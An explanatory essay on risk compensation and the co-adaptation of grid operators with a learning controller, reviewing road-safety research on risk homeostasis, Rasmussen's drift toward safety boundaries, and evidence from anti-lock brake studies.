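# Risk compensation and co-adaptation between human operators and adaptive automation

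## What are risk compensation and co-adaptation?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they believe something protects them. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, which offsets part of the brakes' safety benefit. Road-safety researchers have argued for decades over how large the effect is, mostly by studying equipment that does not change in response to the driver. In co-adaptation, a person and a machine that learns from operating data each change their behaviour in response to the other over time. The open question is whether these two adjustments together use up a safety margin faster than either would alone, and if so, which fixed limits would stop them.

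In a hypothetical electricity grid, a control room operator supervises a controller that decides how much power a long transmission line carries. The company saves money when the line carries more, because distant power is cheaper than power from plants close to the city. But more current heats the wires, and hot wires sag. A line that sags into a tree short-circuits and drops out of service, and its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines that may have little spare capacity. On an ordinary summer day the line fails above 1,000 megawatts, and the controller starts by holding it at 800. The operator watches the loading and can lower it by hand, but has other lines to look after. Once a month, an update changes the controller's policy (its rule for choosing a loading in given conditions) based on the past month's records, which include what the operator did.

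The safety margin is the distance between where a system operates and the boundary beyond which it fails or nobody can recover it. For this line, the margin starts at 200 megawatts. It can shrink even if the load stays the same, since a hot day without wind might lower the failure point to 900 megawatts. The controller is a learning controller, meaning automation whose policy changes with operating data, including data on its operators. The operator, controller and line make up the joint system. The joint system's safety matters most, because a cautious controller helps little if the operator has responded to its caution by asking for more load.

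### Compensation, homeostasis, adaptation

Risk compensation in its simplest form was described before the term existed. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a literature review, quotes Gibson and Crooks, who wrote in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Better brakes shorten the stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and then leaves the same margin relative to it as before.

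Risk compensation can offset some, all, or more than all of a safety measure's benefit. In a hypothetical from Vrolix, engineers show that airbags cut the risk of injury by 25 percent for any given number and severity of crashes. If drivers offset a share *c* of that gain by driving faster or less carefully, the reduction in the injury statistics is (1 − *c*) × 25 percent. The reduction is 15 percent when *c* is 0.4 and zero when *c* is 1. When *c* is above 1, injuries increase. Any *c* greater than zero counts as risk compensation, so a safety measure can cause it and still be well worth having.

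Risk homeostasis is the psychologist Gerald Wilde's much stronger claim that people hold risk at a target level, and that protection changes accident rates only if it changes the target. In the arithmetic above, *c* goes to roughly 1 and stays there. The standard example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head dropped sharply at once, but according to Vrolix, accident rates were back at their old level within a year. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a for-and-against exchange by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, relies on switches of this kind in its case for homeostasis, explaining that drivers were very careful until they found the new arrangement less dangerous than they had feared.

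Sweden is good evidence that people respond to danger they perceive, but it seems weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. The switch gave drivers no lasting protection that riskier driving could have offset, and one would also expect the accident rate to return to its old level if the roads were about as dangerous as before once the confusion had passed.

Behavioural adaptation is the broadest of the terms. In 1987, an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began studying how road users respond to safety improvements. Its report, *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), defines behavioural adaptation as any behaviour that follows a change to the road traffic system and that the initiators of the change did not intend. The behaviour need not be dangerous. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat-belt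 law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent, and drivers there slowed down on expressways compared with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The law was not intended to change speed, so the slowing was behavioural adaptation, but in the opposite direction to risk compensation. Vrolix notes that researchers write mostly about harmful adaptation, which is one reason the two terms are confused.

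Compensation also requires people to notice the protection. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage a driver to go faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. Martens and Jenssen (2012), in *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance*, add that the driver must see some advantage in behaving differently. Both conditions seem easy to meet in the control room. The operator sees a steady line on the screen all day, and both the company and the operator can benefit from using the extra safety margin.

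### Two meanings of "adaptive automation"

In human-factors research, "adaptive automation" usually means shifting tasks between a person and a machine as work proceeds. In a review of the field for manufacturing, Bernabei (2024) contrasts it with the traditional arrangement, in which designers permanently assign each function to one or the other. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* traces the idea to W. B. Rouse, who in 1988 proposed "adaptive aiding", in which automation helps only when human performance would otherwise fall short of what the job requires. A NASA technical memorandum also describes adaptive automation as a method of allocating functions, and cautions that it has many of the same human-factors problems as ordinary automation, along with some of its own.

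A grid company could build adaptive automation with a fixed rule. When the operator has more than five alarms open, the automation takes over the loading of the line, and when the count falls below two, it hands the job back. The division of labour may change many times in a shift, but the rule stays the same, and an engineer could write it out in full on the first day.

The learning controller loads the line all year, so no task moves between it and the operator, but the way it does the job changes. A policy that gave 800 megawatts in January gives 840 in June for the same weather and demand, because five monthly updates have altered it. This is closer to what control engineers call adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters from measurements. Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen this distinction, among others, in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation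 Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) define an adaptive system more broadly, as one that can change its behaviour to meet its users' changing needs, often without their explicit instructions. That definition covers both the alarm rule and the monthly updates.

The kind of co-adaptation that matters in the grid case requires a controller that updates. An operator can adapt to the alarm rule, and can badly misjudge it, but the rule does not change in response. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an engineer could make the alarm threshold depend on past data, and the alarm system would then be a learning controller too.

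### What the operator leaves to the controller

Trust is the operator's expectation that the automation will do its job, while reliance is what the operator leaves to it. The two often go together, but not always. An operator handling three emergencies on other lines relies on the automation whether or not she trusts it, and one who trusts it completely may still check it every ten minutes because the company requires it.

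Complacency is harder to identify. It means monitoring automation less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. An operator who checks the line once an hour is not complacent if the controller almost never errs and an error would do little harm, but may be if the line feeds a hospital district in a heat wave. Establishing complacency therefore requires not only a low rate of checking but also some estimate of how often the controller fails and what a failure would do. If the controller changes every month, last year's estimate may no longer hold.

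An override is an action by the operator that replaces or corrects what the controller does, such as reducing the load on the line from 840 megawatts to 800. With a learning controller, an override restores the margin that afternoon and also goes into the records used for the next update. Afternoons without an override are recorded too, but the records don't show whether the operator agreed with the loading, was busy elsewhere, or never looked.

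### Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary

None of this explains why the margin would keep shrinking. A driver with new brakes might settle into a slightly shorter gap and stay there. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known explanation for continued shrinking, drawing on decades of research into industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

Rasmussen models work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy for the firm, unacceptable workload for the staff, and the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which errors and accidents occur. Instructions never settle every detail, so workers have considerable freedom to try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Two pressures give this motion a direction. Management pushes to lower costs, and staff find ways of working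 that take less effort. Both pressures lead toward the third boundary, and Rasmussen argues that the result is very likely a systematic migration toward it. Safety campaigns counteract this migration only while they are sustained.

This migration is usually called drift, a gradual movement of normal operation toward the safety boundary without any single decision to go there. In the grid case, the cost slope is the money saved on each extra megawatt. The effort slope is the attention an override takes, and perhaps a phone call to explain it. Once the line has run at 830 megawatts and nothing has happened, 830 starts to be treated as normal.

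Rasmussen argues that people do not stop at a safe distance from the boundary because it is hard to see, partly as a result of good engineering. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so when one layer fails the others hold, and a person who weakens one layer sees no effect. Where the boundary lies for one person also depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. For the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, Rasmussen maps decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths, standing orders and time pressure. Different departments made them at different times, each trying to cut costs locally, and no one in the daily work could easily see how they combined. A power grid has the same structure. Whether 840 megawatts is safe on one line depends on how much spare capacity the neighbouring lines have, and the operator of those lines may be counting on spare capacity on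 this one.

Rasmussen's model implies that if designers use protective equipment to widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, people's natural adaptation will use up the extra room. He cites anti-lock brakes as an example. Wilde would attribute this to a target level of risk, but Rasmussen thinks people stay near the edge of control because they respond to how the system handles, not to an abstract quantity such as risk. He also warns that a redesign may leave people worse off than before if it makes the loss of control more abrupt, because once they have moved back toward the edge, their safety depends on how easily they can recover there.

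Rasmussen supports the model with court reports on major accidents, including Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. These reports show that drift preceded some disasters, but not how common drift is, because firms that felt the same pressures without drifting do not generate court reports. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the model into a computer simulation, which reproduced the behaviour he described. The forces he names are therefore enough to produce drift, at least in a model built from them, but only measurement can settle how strong they are in a real control room.

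In Rasmussen's model, people search the space of possible ways to work, while the machinery stays fixed. A learning controller would also search that space. If its designers reward it for power delivered, its objective includes the cost gradient from the start.

### The claim in four premises

The worry about co-adaptation is then an argument with four premises, each of which could be false.

1. Operators spend protection. Because the controller keeps the line steady, they accept more load, take on more lines, or let the margin get thinner before they step in.
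2. The controller learns from their changed behaviour. Fewer overrides at 840 megawatts lead, through the monthly update, to a policy that chooses 840 more often, or 860.
3. Each change encourages the other. Another quiet month at the higher loading makes the operator readier to leave the line alone, and the next set of records contains still fewer corrections.
4. Correction arrives too late or too weakly. Nothing in the joint system pushes the loading back down before the margin is too thin to absorb a bad day.

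The first premise alone is ordinary risk compensation, and there is direct evidence on it from roads and cockpits. The second depends partly on design, since engineers choose what goes into the update. They could leave the overrides out, or not count a missing override as approval.

The third premise sets the direction of the loop, but the loop could also run the other way. An operator who notices the line creeping up to 840 may become suspicious and override more, and the next update would then bring the loading down. The two adaptations would then limit each other. The premise also needs to be read more exactly than it usually is. Suppose that an operator facing a fixed controller would give up 30 megawatts of margin in a year, and that the controller, learning beside an operator who never changed, would give up 40. A joint loss of 70 would be faster than either alone but only the sum of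 the two separate losses, whereas a joint loss of 110 would mean that each adaptation had enlarged the other.

The fourth premise concerns timing and measurement. Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and on this line the loading is measured continuously but the distance to failure hardly ever is. The operator, or an engineer who reviewed the updates, could lower the loading at any time if either had a reason to. But the line works perfectly well at 860 megawatts on a mild day. It may be several years before a hot, windless afternoon lowers the failure point to 900 while a neighbouring line is out of service and its power has to flow along other lines. By then, the monthly updates will have been based on dozens of uneventful months.

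## Why would safer equipment lead people to take more risk?

The claim that operators take more risk when they are better protected rests mostly on research about drivers, and researchers disagree about why drivers would do it. Suppose a device halves the chance of a crash at every speed. If drivers kept to their old habits, crashes would halve too. Wilde expects drivers to speed up until they crash about as often per hour as before. Economists expect them to speed up less than that, so that crashes still fall, but by less than half. Other psychologists think drivers' response depends on whether the device changes how driving feels.

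### Risk as a thermostat setting

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, applied the idea of a target level of risk to whole populations. He describes the mechanism in *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia. A driver compares the risk they perceive with the level they will accept, and adjusts their driving until the two match. The actions of all drivers over a year produce that year's accidents. Those accidents change how risky driving seems to the survivors, who then adjust their driving again. Wilde compares this to a thermostat. A slow or insensitive thermostat lets the temperature swing widely, but the average stays at the setting.

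Drivers might misjudge the benefit of the halving device at first, and accidents would fall for a while. Once people noticed, they would drive faster or pay less attention until the accident rate per hour returned to its old level. For a lasting reduction, Wilde would lower the target level of risk, preferably by rewarding people for driving without accidents.

In *Risk homeostasis theory applied to a fictitious instance*, Wilde calls drivers utility maximisers, who aim for the level of accident risk that brings them the greatest net benefit from driving, rather than the lowest level. He doesn't claim that people enjoy danger. The target level is less fixed than it sounds, because a device that makes speed less dangerous also changes the advantages and disadvantages from which Wilde derives the target, so he needs another reason to suppose that it stays the same.

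Whether the accident rate falls also depends on whether it is measured per hour or per kilometre. *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (Jackson, 1991), a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada, gives Wilde's formula as A = R × H × N, where A is the population's total accident loss, R the average target risk, H the average hours each person spends on the road, and N the number of people. The formula does not include distance, so if better cars and roads let everyone travel twice as far in the same hours, accidents per kilometre would halve while R stayed the same.

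### Risk as a price

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, studied the car safety rules that the United States introduced in the 1960s. He treated a higher probability of death as the price of "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. A safety device lowers that price. People tend to buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper, so they drive more intensively and end up with more risk than the engineers calculated. Vrolix points out that this reasoning does not determine how much more.

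Peltzman's statistical conclusion was stronger than his theory required. He found that the rules had not reduced the highway death rate at all, and that some deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. Robertson disputed this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), citing several researchers who had found that belts and vehicle standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants.

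Janssen and Tenkink modelled the trade-off in *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* (1988), assuming that drivers choose the speed with the greatest overall benefit. They showed that risk homeostasis follows only under very restrictive conditions, but that under more general conditions drivers still cancel a considerable part of the expected safety gain.

A hypothetical driver makes a 100-kilometre trip and values an hour at $20, so at *v* kilometres per hour the trip costs 2,000/*v* dollars in time. The expected crash cost, which is the chance of a crash times its cost to the driver, is $5 at 100 km/h and grows with the fourth power of speed. The driver wants to minimize the sum of these two costs.

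| Speed (km/h) | Time cost | Crash cost, no device | Total, no device | Crash cost, device | Total, device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $22.22 | $3.28 | $25.50 | $1.64 | $23.86 |
| 100 | $20.00 | $5.00 | **$25.00** | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| 110 | $18.18 | $7.32 | $25.50 | $3.66 | $21.84 |
| 115 | $17.39 | $8.75 | $26.14 | $4.37 | **$21.76** |
| 120 | $16.67 | $10.37 | $27.03 | $5.18 | $21.85 |

The device raises the best speed from 100 to about 115 km/h. The expected crash cost falls from $5.00 to $4.37, a reduction of 13 percent instead of 50, so the offset share *c* is about 0.75. The driver gets home eight minutes earlier and is slightly safer.

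The size of the offset depends on how steeply risk grows with speed. The steepness, *s*, is the percentage by which the crash cost rises when speed rises by one percent, which is 4 in the table. At the best speed, going slightly faster saves exactly as much time cost as it adds in crash cost, so the crash cost equals the time cost divided by *s*. If *s* is the same at every speed, a driver who speeds up ends with a lower time cost and therefore a lower crash cost, so the offset is partial. With an *s* of 2, the driver goes 26 percent faster and *c* is 0.59. With an *s* of 10, the driver goes only 7 percent faster, but *c* is 0.88, because even a small increase in speed uses up most of the protection when risk climbs steeply.

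For a complete offset, the crash-cost curve has to flatten at higher speeds. Suppose the crash cost without the device is $5.00 at 100 km/h, $7.50 at 110, $9.50 at 120, $10.80 at 130 and $14.00 at 140. The driver still chooses 100 without the device. With it, the total cost is lowest at 130, where the device halves the crash cost from $10.80 to $5.40. That is more than the $5.00 at 100 without the device, so *c* is above 1, and the device has made a sensible driver less safe. If the crash cost without the device were $10.00 at 130, the offset would be exactly complete.

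The risks so far are per trip. Measured per hour, the driver in the table shows almost perfect homeostasis. The expected crash cost is $5.00 for a one-hour trip before the change and $4.37 for a 52-minute trip after it, or about $5 an hour in both cases. This happens whenever *s* is constant, even though the driver has no target risk, only a price for time. Finding that accidents per hour stayed constant after every safety measure would therefore not show that Wilde's thermostat exists.

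How steeply collision risk rises with speed is uncertain. *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed*, a guide for road authorities, reports almost as many results as there are researchers. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans also doubts that saving time matters to drivers as much as these models assume. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he mentions a survey in Kuwait one August in which 30 percent of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around in their air-conditioned cars to keep cool. Such drivers have little reason to use added protection to arrive sooner, though they might still use it to have more fun or pay less attention.

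### Comfort and difficulty

The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala, first with Risto Näätänen and later alone, proposed that drivers mostly feel no risk. They keep margins that feel comfortable, such as the gap to the car ahead or the room left in a bend, and react when a margin becomes uncomfortable. Until then, they choose their speed out of hurry, habit or enjoyment. Summala's prediction for the halving device therefore depends on how it halves the risk. If it shortens the stopping distance, the old gap feels larger than necessary, and drivers close it. If drivers don't notice its effect, their margins feel the same as before and crashes halve.

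Ray Fuller, an Irish psychologist, first argued that drivers learn to avoid threats, and later that they keep the difficulty of driving roughly constant. Difficulty depends on the demands of the road and what the driver can do at that moment, and drivers can adjust it most easily by changing speed. A device that makes the car easier to control leaves the driver with spare capacity, which they may use to go faster or to look at a phone. Under Fuller's theory, a device that halves the crash risk without making driving any easier should not change how people drive. Evans describes an experiment in which Fuller had 12 army drivers follow another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days. They left longer gaps as they tired, which fits the theory because a longer gap makes driving less demanding. Wilde could explain the result just as easily, since a tired driver also faces a higher risk.

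In *System Theory and Individual Risk*, Koornstra tries to reconcile these accounts by combining the arousal that risk brings with the fear of it, and treats Näätänen and Summala's zero-risk model as a special case. But the accounts predict different behavior in the control room. A controller that keeps the transmission line steady makes the operator's job easier without showing how close the line is to failure. On Fuller's view, the operator will use the freed time to manage other lines. On Summala's, the operator will accept more load until the line feels too close to its limit, which it may not at 860 megawatts on a mild day. Neither response depends on the actual risk, so either could use up more margin than the controller added. Trust could separately have the same effect, since an operator who trusts the controller may check it less, even without trying to get more out of the line.

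### Experiments with drivers and games

Experimenters can control the danger and count every accident, which nobody can do on a public road. They can't expose people to real injury, so they use small fines, lost points or simulated crashes instead.

In an early gambling game by Cownie, which Jackson reviews, seven people took about the same risk however hazardous the round was, as Wilde would predict, but the sample was very small. A later experiment by Wilde, Claxton-Oldfield and Platenius supported the theory less well. Participants had to press a button as close as possible to 800 milliseconds after a red light came on. They earned more the closer they got, but if they were late they risked a penalty, with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7. People compensated for the higher probability by pressing earlier, but their losses were still considerably larger than with the lower one. The losses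 would have been equal if people had been holding them at a target. The experimenters suggested that people may have cared more about doing the task well than about the money.

Evans and Herman tested compensation with a real car on two private roads. Drivers waiting to cross in front of an oncoming car decided when it had come too close. When the experimenters restored the waiting car's full acceleration after restricting it, drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. The extra power alone would have added 0.50 seconds of safety margin, so the shorter gaps offset about three-quarters of the gain. This is good evidence that drivers offset much but not all of a safety gain, at least when they can feel the change and have practised with it.

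In his own study, Jackson put 24 drivers in a simulator for four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of a high or low speed limit and a penalty of 50 cents or two dollars for causing an accident. Every session also had fines for speeding. Wilde's theory predicts more accidents when the penalty is lower, but similar numbers under both speed limits, because drivers who have to slow down will take risks in other ways. Jackson's results matched both predictions. Peltzman would also expect more crashes when the penalty is lower, so that result does little to separate the theories. The speed-limit result is more distinctive, but with only 24 drivers, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none.

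In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor tested 70 people, half aged 18 to 30 and half 45 to 60, in two simulated drives. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 miles per hour in the first drive and 30 to 40 in the second, while oncoming traffic kept the same speed. Faster cars ahead leave less time to overtake, so the researchers considered the second drive more dangerous. In that drive, people hit other vehicles significantly less often and made fewer risky overtakes (those started with an oncoming car in view). The researchers read this as overcompensation, and as the clearest simulator support yet for Wilde's theory.

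The simulator study by Hoyes and colleagues offers only limited support for the idea that drivers try to hold total risk steady. Participants adjusted their overtaking in the more dangerous drive, but they also drove faster and followed more closely, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. The traffic ahead was also faster in that drive, which gives people less reason to overtake. Hoyes and colleagues reply that people in earlier studies with the simulator still overtook cars at up to 40 miles per hour, and that two pilot participants judged the faster condition more hazardous. But participants completed fewer overtakes in that condition, so having less reason to overtake may explain part of the drop in collisions. The study also made driving more dangerous instead of safer, and people who become more cautious when they see a danger won't necessarily take more risk when an engineer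 removes one.

### Could any result count against target risk?

The most direct objection to Wilde is that driving has become much safer. According to Evans, US deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde expects rates per kilometre to fall, because people use safer roads and cars to travel farther and faster. But average speeds would have had to rise about tenfold to keep deaths per hour the same, and Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from distance to time could account for such a large drop.

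Wilde also relies on deaths per head of population, which he says showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, O'Neill and Williams say that the US rate per head fell by 26 percent between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18 percent after that. Wilde explains some of the declines by arguing that people accept less risk when unemployment is high. His measure has another problem. In his own formula, the loss per head is the risk per hour multiplied by the hours spent on the road (R × H), so if people came to spend more hours on the road, a constant rate per head would mean that the risk per hour had fallen.

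Critics also doubt that people can perceive the changes they are supposed to respond to. Frank McKenna, a British psychologist, objected that complete compensation requires people to be able to detect changes in accident risk and offset them. Someone who crashes on average once in 15 years would need decades to learn from experience that a device had reduced the rate to once in 30. O'Neill and Williams ask whether motorists were supposed to study the national accident tables each year. They accept that drivers may respond to protection they can feel at the wheel, but not to airbags. Evans finds no case in which a safety change that road users could not see produced a measurable response, and his estimate for compulsory seat belts puts *c* between −0.2 and 0.1. Wilde, however, cites an experiment by Janssen in which people who did not usually wear seat belts drove faster and followed more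 closely once they had to wear them.

Wilde argues that errors and delays in perceiving risk affect only how much the accident rate fluctuates, unless people consistently over- or underestimate the risk. This seems not to hold for changes too small to notice. A thermostat that cannot detect a change of less than three degrees will not correct a lasting change of two, so the average temperature will shift. Similarly, many safety measures may change the risk too little for any driver to notice.

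More fundamentally, nobody has measured target risk separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If accidents stay level after a safety measure, Wilde can say that the target held. If they fall, he can say that feedback is slow or that the target dropped. If they rise, he can say that people overestimated the protection. Hoyes and colleagues concede that, over the short term, "any finding could have been reconciled" with the theory. Evans complains that its defenders gave up claims about observable consequences as refutations accumulated. He allows that a belted driver on a modern motorway might feel as safe as someone on a country road in 1920, but says that this is a different claim from the one about accident rates.

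Wilde defends risk homeostasis by arguing that it can be tested by changing people's motives. He cites a review of over 120 evaluations of workplace accident prevention, in which incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements. This supports using incentives, but a utility model without a target level of risk also predicts that rewards work. Homeostasis differs in claiming that engineering alone achieves nothing lasting. Wilde argued that only experiments could test this claim fairly, because official statistics on real roads miss too much of the total accident loss. In his own button-pressing experiment, participants compensated only partly for the change in risk.

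Researchers could make the theory testable by measuring the target level of risk first. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* (2026) describes a computer test, derived from Wilde's theory, that comes closer to measuring it. People watch 24 traffic situations twice, and on the second viewing press a key at the point where they would no longer carry out the manoeuvre. This measures accepted risk without relying on accident statistics, although the distance at which someone gives up seems more like one of Summala's margins than a probability of crashing. To support homeostasis, researchers would need to take such a measure before drivers get a new safety device, and show that it predicts the accident rate to which they return.

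## Did anti-lock brakes and similar devices change how people drive?

Researchers have compared what engineers promised with what drivers did more closely for anti-lock brakes than for any other safety device. When someone brakes hard in a car without them, the wheels can lock, and the car slides without responding to the steering wheel. An anti-lock system eases and reapplies the brakes so that the wheels keep turning. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), a report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes track tests in which the system shortened stops on almost every surface but lengthened them by 27 percent on loose gravel. A German forecast, which Evans cites in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), suggested that fitting the system to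 every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes.

### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes, and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. They wanted to test whether the brakes would fail to reduce accidents in the long run, as Wilde's theory implies. Random assignment is rare in this field and very useful, because it keeps drivers' choice of car from skewing the comparison. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports a German ranking of 70 car models in which sporty cars with excellent safety equipment had some of the highest accident rates. Because those drivers chose their own cars, the equipment may have encouraged fast driving, or fast drivers may just buy sporty cars.

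Later writers report the result differently. According to Pfafferott, drivers with anti-lock brakes had "rather more" accidents than drivers who covered the same mileage without them, while Evans reports no overall difference. Wilde's longer account reconciles the two. The company's taxis had 747 accidents, and the rate was slightly higher in the cabs with anti-lock brakes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

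So the trial doesn't show that the brakes caused accidents or rule out a modest benefit. If the 747 accidents were split about evenly between the two groups, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 15 percent in either direction, which is as large as the benefit in the German forecast.

Wilde says that cabs with anti-lock brakes had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault, and clearly more that were someone else's. He also says that accidents were equally severe in cabs with and without them, whereas Evans understood the study to suggest that the crashes the brakes prevented were worse than those they caused, so the brakes reduced harm overall.

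The researchers couldn't tell from accident counts alone whether anyone drove differently, so in 1985 and 1986 they recorded the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes. According to Wilde, hidden instruments registered extremely hard braking more often in the anti-lock cabs. Observers rode as passengers without knowing which brakes the cab had. They rated the anti-lock drivers as turning more sharply, keeping to their lane less accurately and getting into more situations where someone had to react quickly to avoid a collision. The anti-lock cabs were faster at only one of four measuring points. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer, and overestimating how much the brakes protected them in some conditions. This seems to be much better evidence of risk compensation than the accident total, since the observers'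 expectations about anti-lock brakes could not have biased their ratings.

A second taxi study, in Oslo, observed drivers without their knowledge, though it had no random assignment. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead significantly more closely. They did not go faster, perhaps because dense traffic kept drivers from choosing their speed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but differences between the drivers or their cars may explain both findings.

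Gibson and Crooks expected drivers with better brakes to follow more closely. Mazzae and colleagues cite an experiment in which anti-lock brakes shortened stops from 90 km/h by as much as 30 metres, with the clearest gains on wet roads. A car at that speed covers 25 metres in a second, so a driver whose stops were 30 metres shorter could follow 1.2 seconds closer with the same margin. Anti-lock brakes shorten stops less on dry roads, so a driver who kept the shorter gap there would have less margin than before.

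### Speeds on Ohio highways

Unlike most motorists, taxi drivers spend all day at the wheel and usually earn more if they finish a trip sooner. To find out whether ordinary motorists also compensate, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speed of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four divided highways in Ohio. They filmed the number plates from behind, so that drivers would not notice until it was too late to slow down, and used state and manufacturers' records to identify which vehicles had anti-lock brakes.

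Drivers with anti-lock brakes averaged 69.9 mph, and those without averaged 69.5. After adjusting for site, model year and wet or dry pavement, the researchers found that the brakes had no significant effect on speed (p = 0.86). The unadjusted gap would be significant in a sample this large, but drivers of the newest cars went about 1 mph faster than drivers of older ones, and newer cars were presumably more likely to have the brakes. The researchers also report that brake type made no significant difference within any speed group, but for the groups of vehicles going at least 66, 67, 68 and 69 mph, their table gives p-values between 0.001 and 0.011, all below their significance threshold of 0.05.

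Even if the difference is real, it is tiny. If crash costs rise with the fourth power of speed, as in the earlier worked example, an extra 0.4 mph raises them by just over 2 percent, which could not cancel a benefit of 10 or 15 percent.

Mazzae and colleagues conclude that average drivers were not adapting to anti-lock brakes, but their measurements are too limited to support such a broad conclusion. They recorded only speed, in daylight, mostly on straight highways, and rarely while rain or snow was falling. The Oslo study agrees with theirs on speed but found a change in following distance, which they did not measure.

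Still, ordinary motorists probably respond less to anti-lock brakes than taxi drivers do. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, and many others did not know what the brakes did. In one of the agency's track experiments, researchers pushed a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers. On dry pavement, 69 percent of them did not brake hard enough to lock the wheels or activate the anti-lock system, and people who brake like that in an emergency will rarely feel the system working.

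Practice seems to affect whether people drive faster with anti-lock brakes. In a closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which Mazzae and colleagues summarise, 40 people drove with anti-lock brakes after hearing about the benefits. Half of them had also spent 30 minutes practising emergency stops. Those who had practised drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, but those who had only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster. Most car owners are more like those who had not practised, since 65 percent of those with anti-lock brakes in the telephone survey had received no instruction.

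### Fewer crashes of one kind, more of another

If ordinary motorists barely changed their speed, something else must explain the disappointing US crash records. In an early NHTSA analysis (1994), Kahane found that cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles on wet roads but ran off the road more often. Evans found similarly mixed results in data from five states.

He compared seven General Motors models from 1992, when anti-lock brakes became standard on them, with the same models from 1991. In Texas, the 1992 cars had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, a ratio of 0.186, compared with 0.251 for the 1991 cars. Anti-lock brakes don't explain all of this gap, because 1992 cars of other makes also had relatively fewer wet-road crashes than 1991 cars. With this general difference removed, the cars with anti-lock brakes had an 18 percent lower crash risk on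 wet roads in Texas and a 10 percent lower risk across the five states.

| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, with another vehicle, wet road | −24% | Kahane |
| Non-fatal, with another vehicle, wet road | −14% | Kahane |
| Fatal, running off the road | +28% | Kahane |
| Non-fatal, running off the road | +19% | Kahane |
| All crashes on wet roads, relative to dry | −10% (± 3) | Evans |
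| Hitting a pedestrian | −22% (± 11) | Evans |
| Rolling over | +39% (± 16) | Evans |
| Hitting the car ahead, wet road | −32% (± 8) | Evans |
| Being hit from behind, wet road | +30% (± 14) | Evans |

*The figures in brackets are one standard error.*

The last two rows show how a crash total can stay level even if nobody takes more risk. If 100 cars without anti-lock brakes hit the car ahead on wet roads in a year, and another 100 are hit from behind, the numbers with anti-lock brakes would be 68 and 130. The total falls only from 200 to 198, although these drivers now cause about a third fewer collisions. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room, and a driver with ordinary brakes may hit it. This could explain why the Munich cabs had more accidents that were not the taxi driver's fault. Another possible explanation is that drivers who trust their brakes brake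 later and harder, as the Munich instruments suggest. But any increase caused only by the difference in stopping distances should disappear once every car has the same brakes.

Run-off-road crashes are harder to explain. Drivers might misuse the brakes. The pedal can pulse or vibrate when an anti-lock system activates, and the telephone survey found that some people misread such signals in ways that could lead them to lift their foot. Alternatively, drivers might steer too much. Jerking the steering wheel in a panic does almost nothing when the front wheels are locked, but with anti-lock brakes the car turns and may leave the road. NHTSA tested the steering explanation in a simulator and on wet and dry tracks. Drivers sometimes steered excessively, but they did not leave the road in significant numbers.

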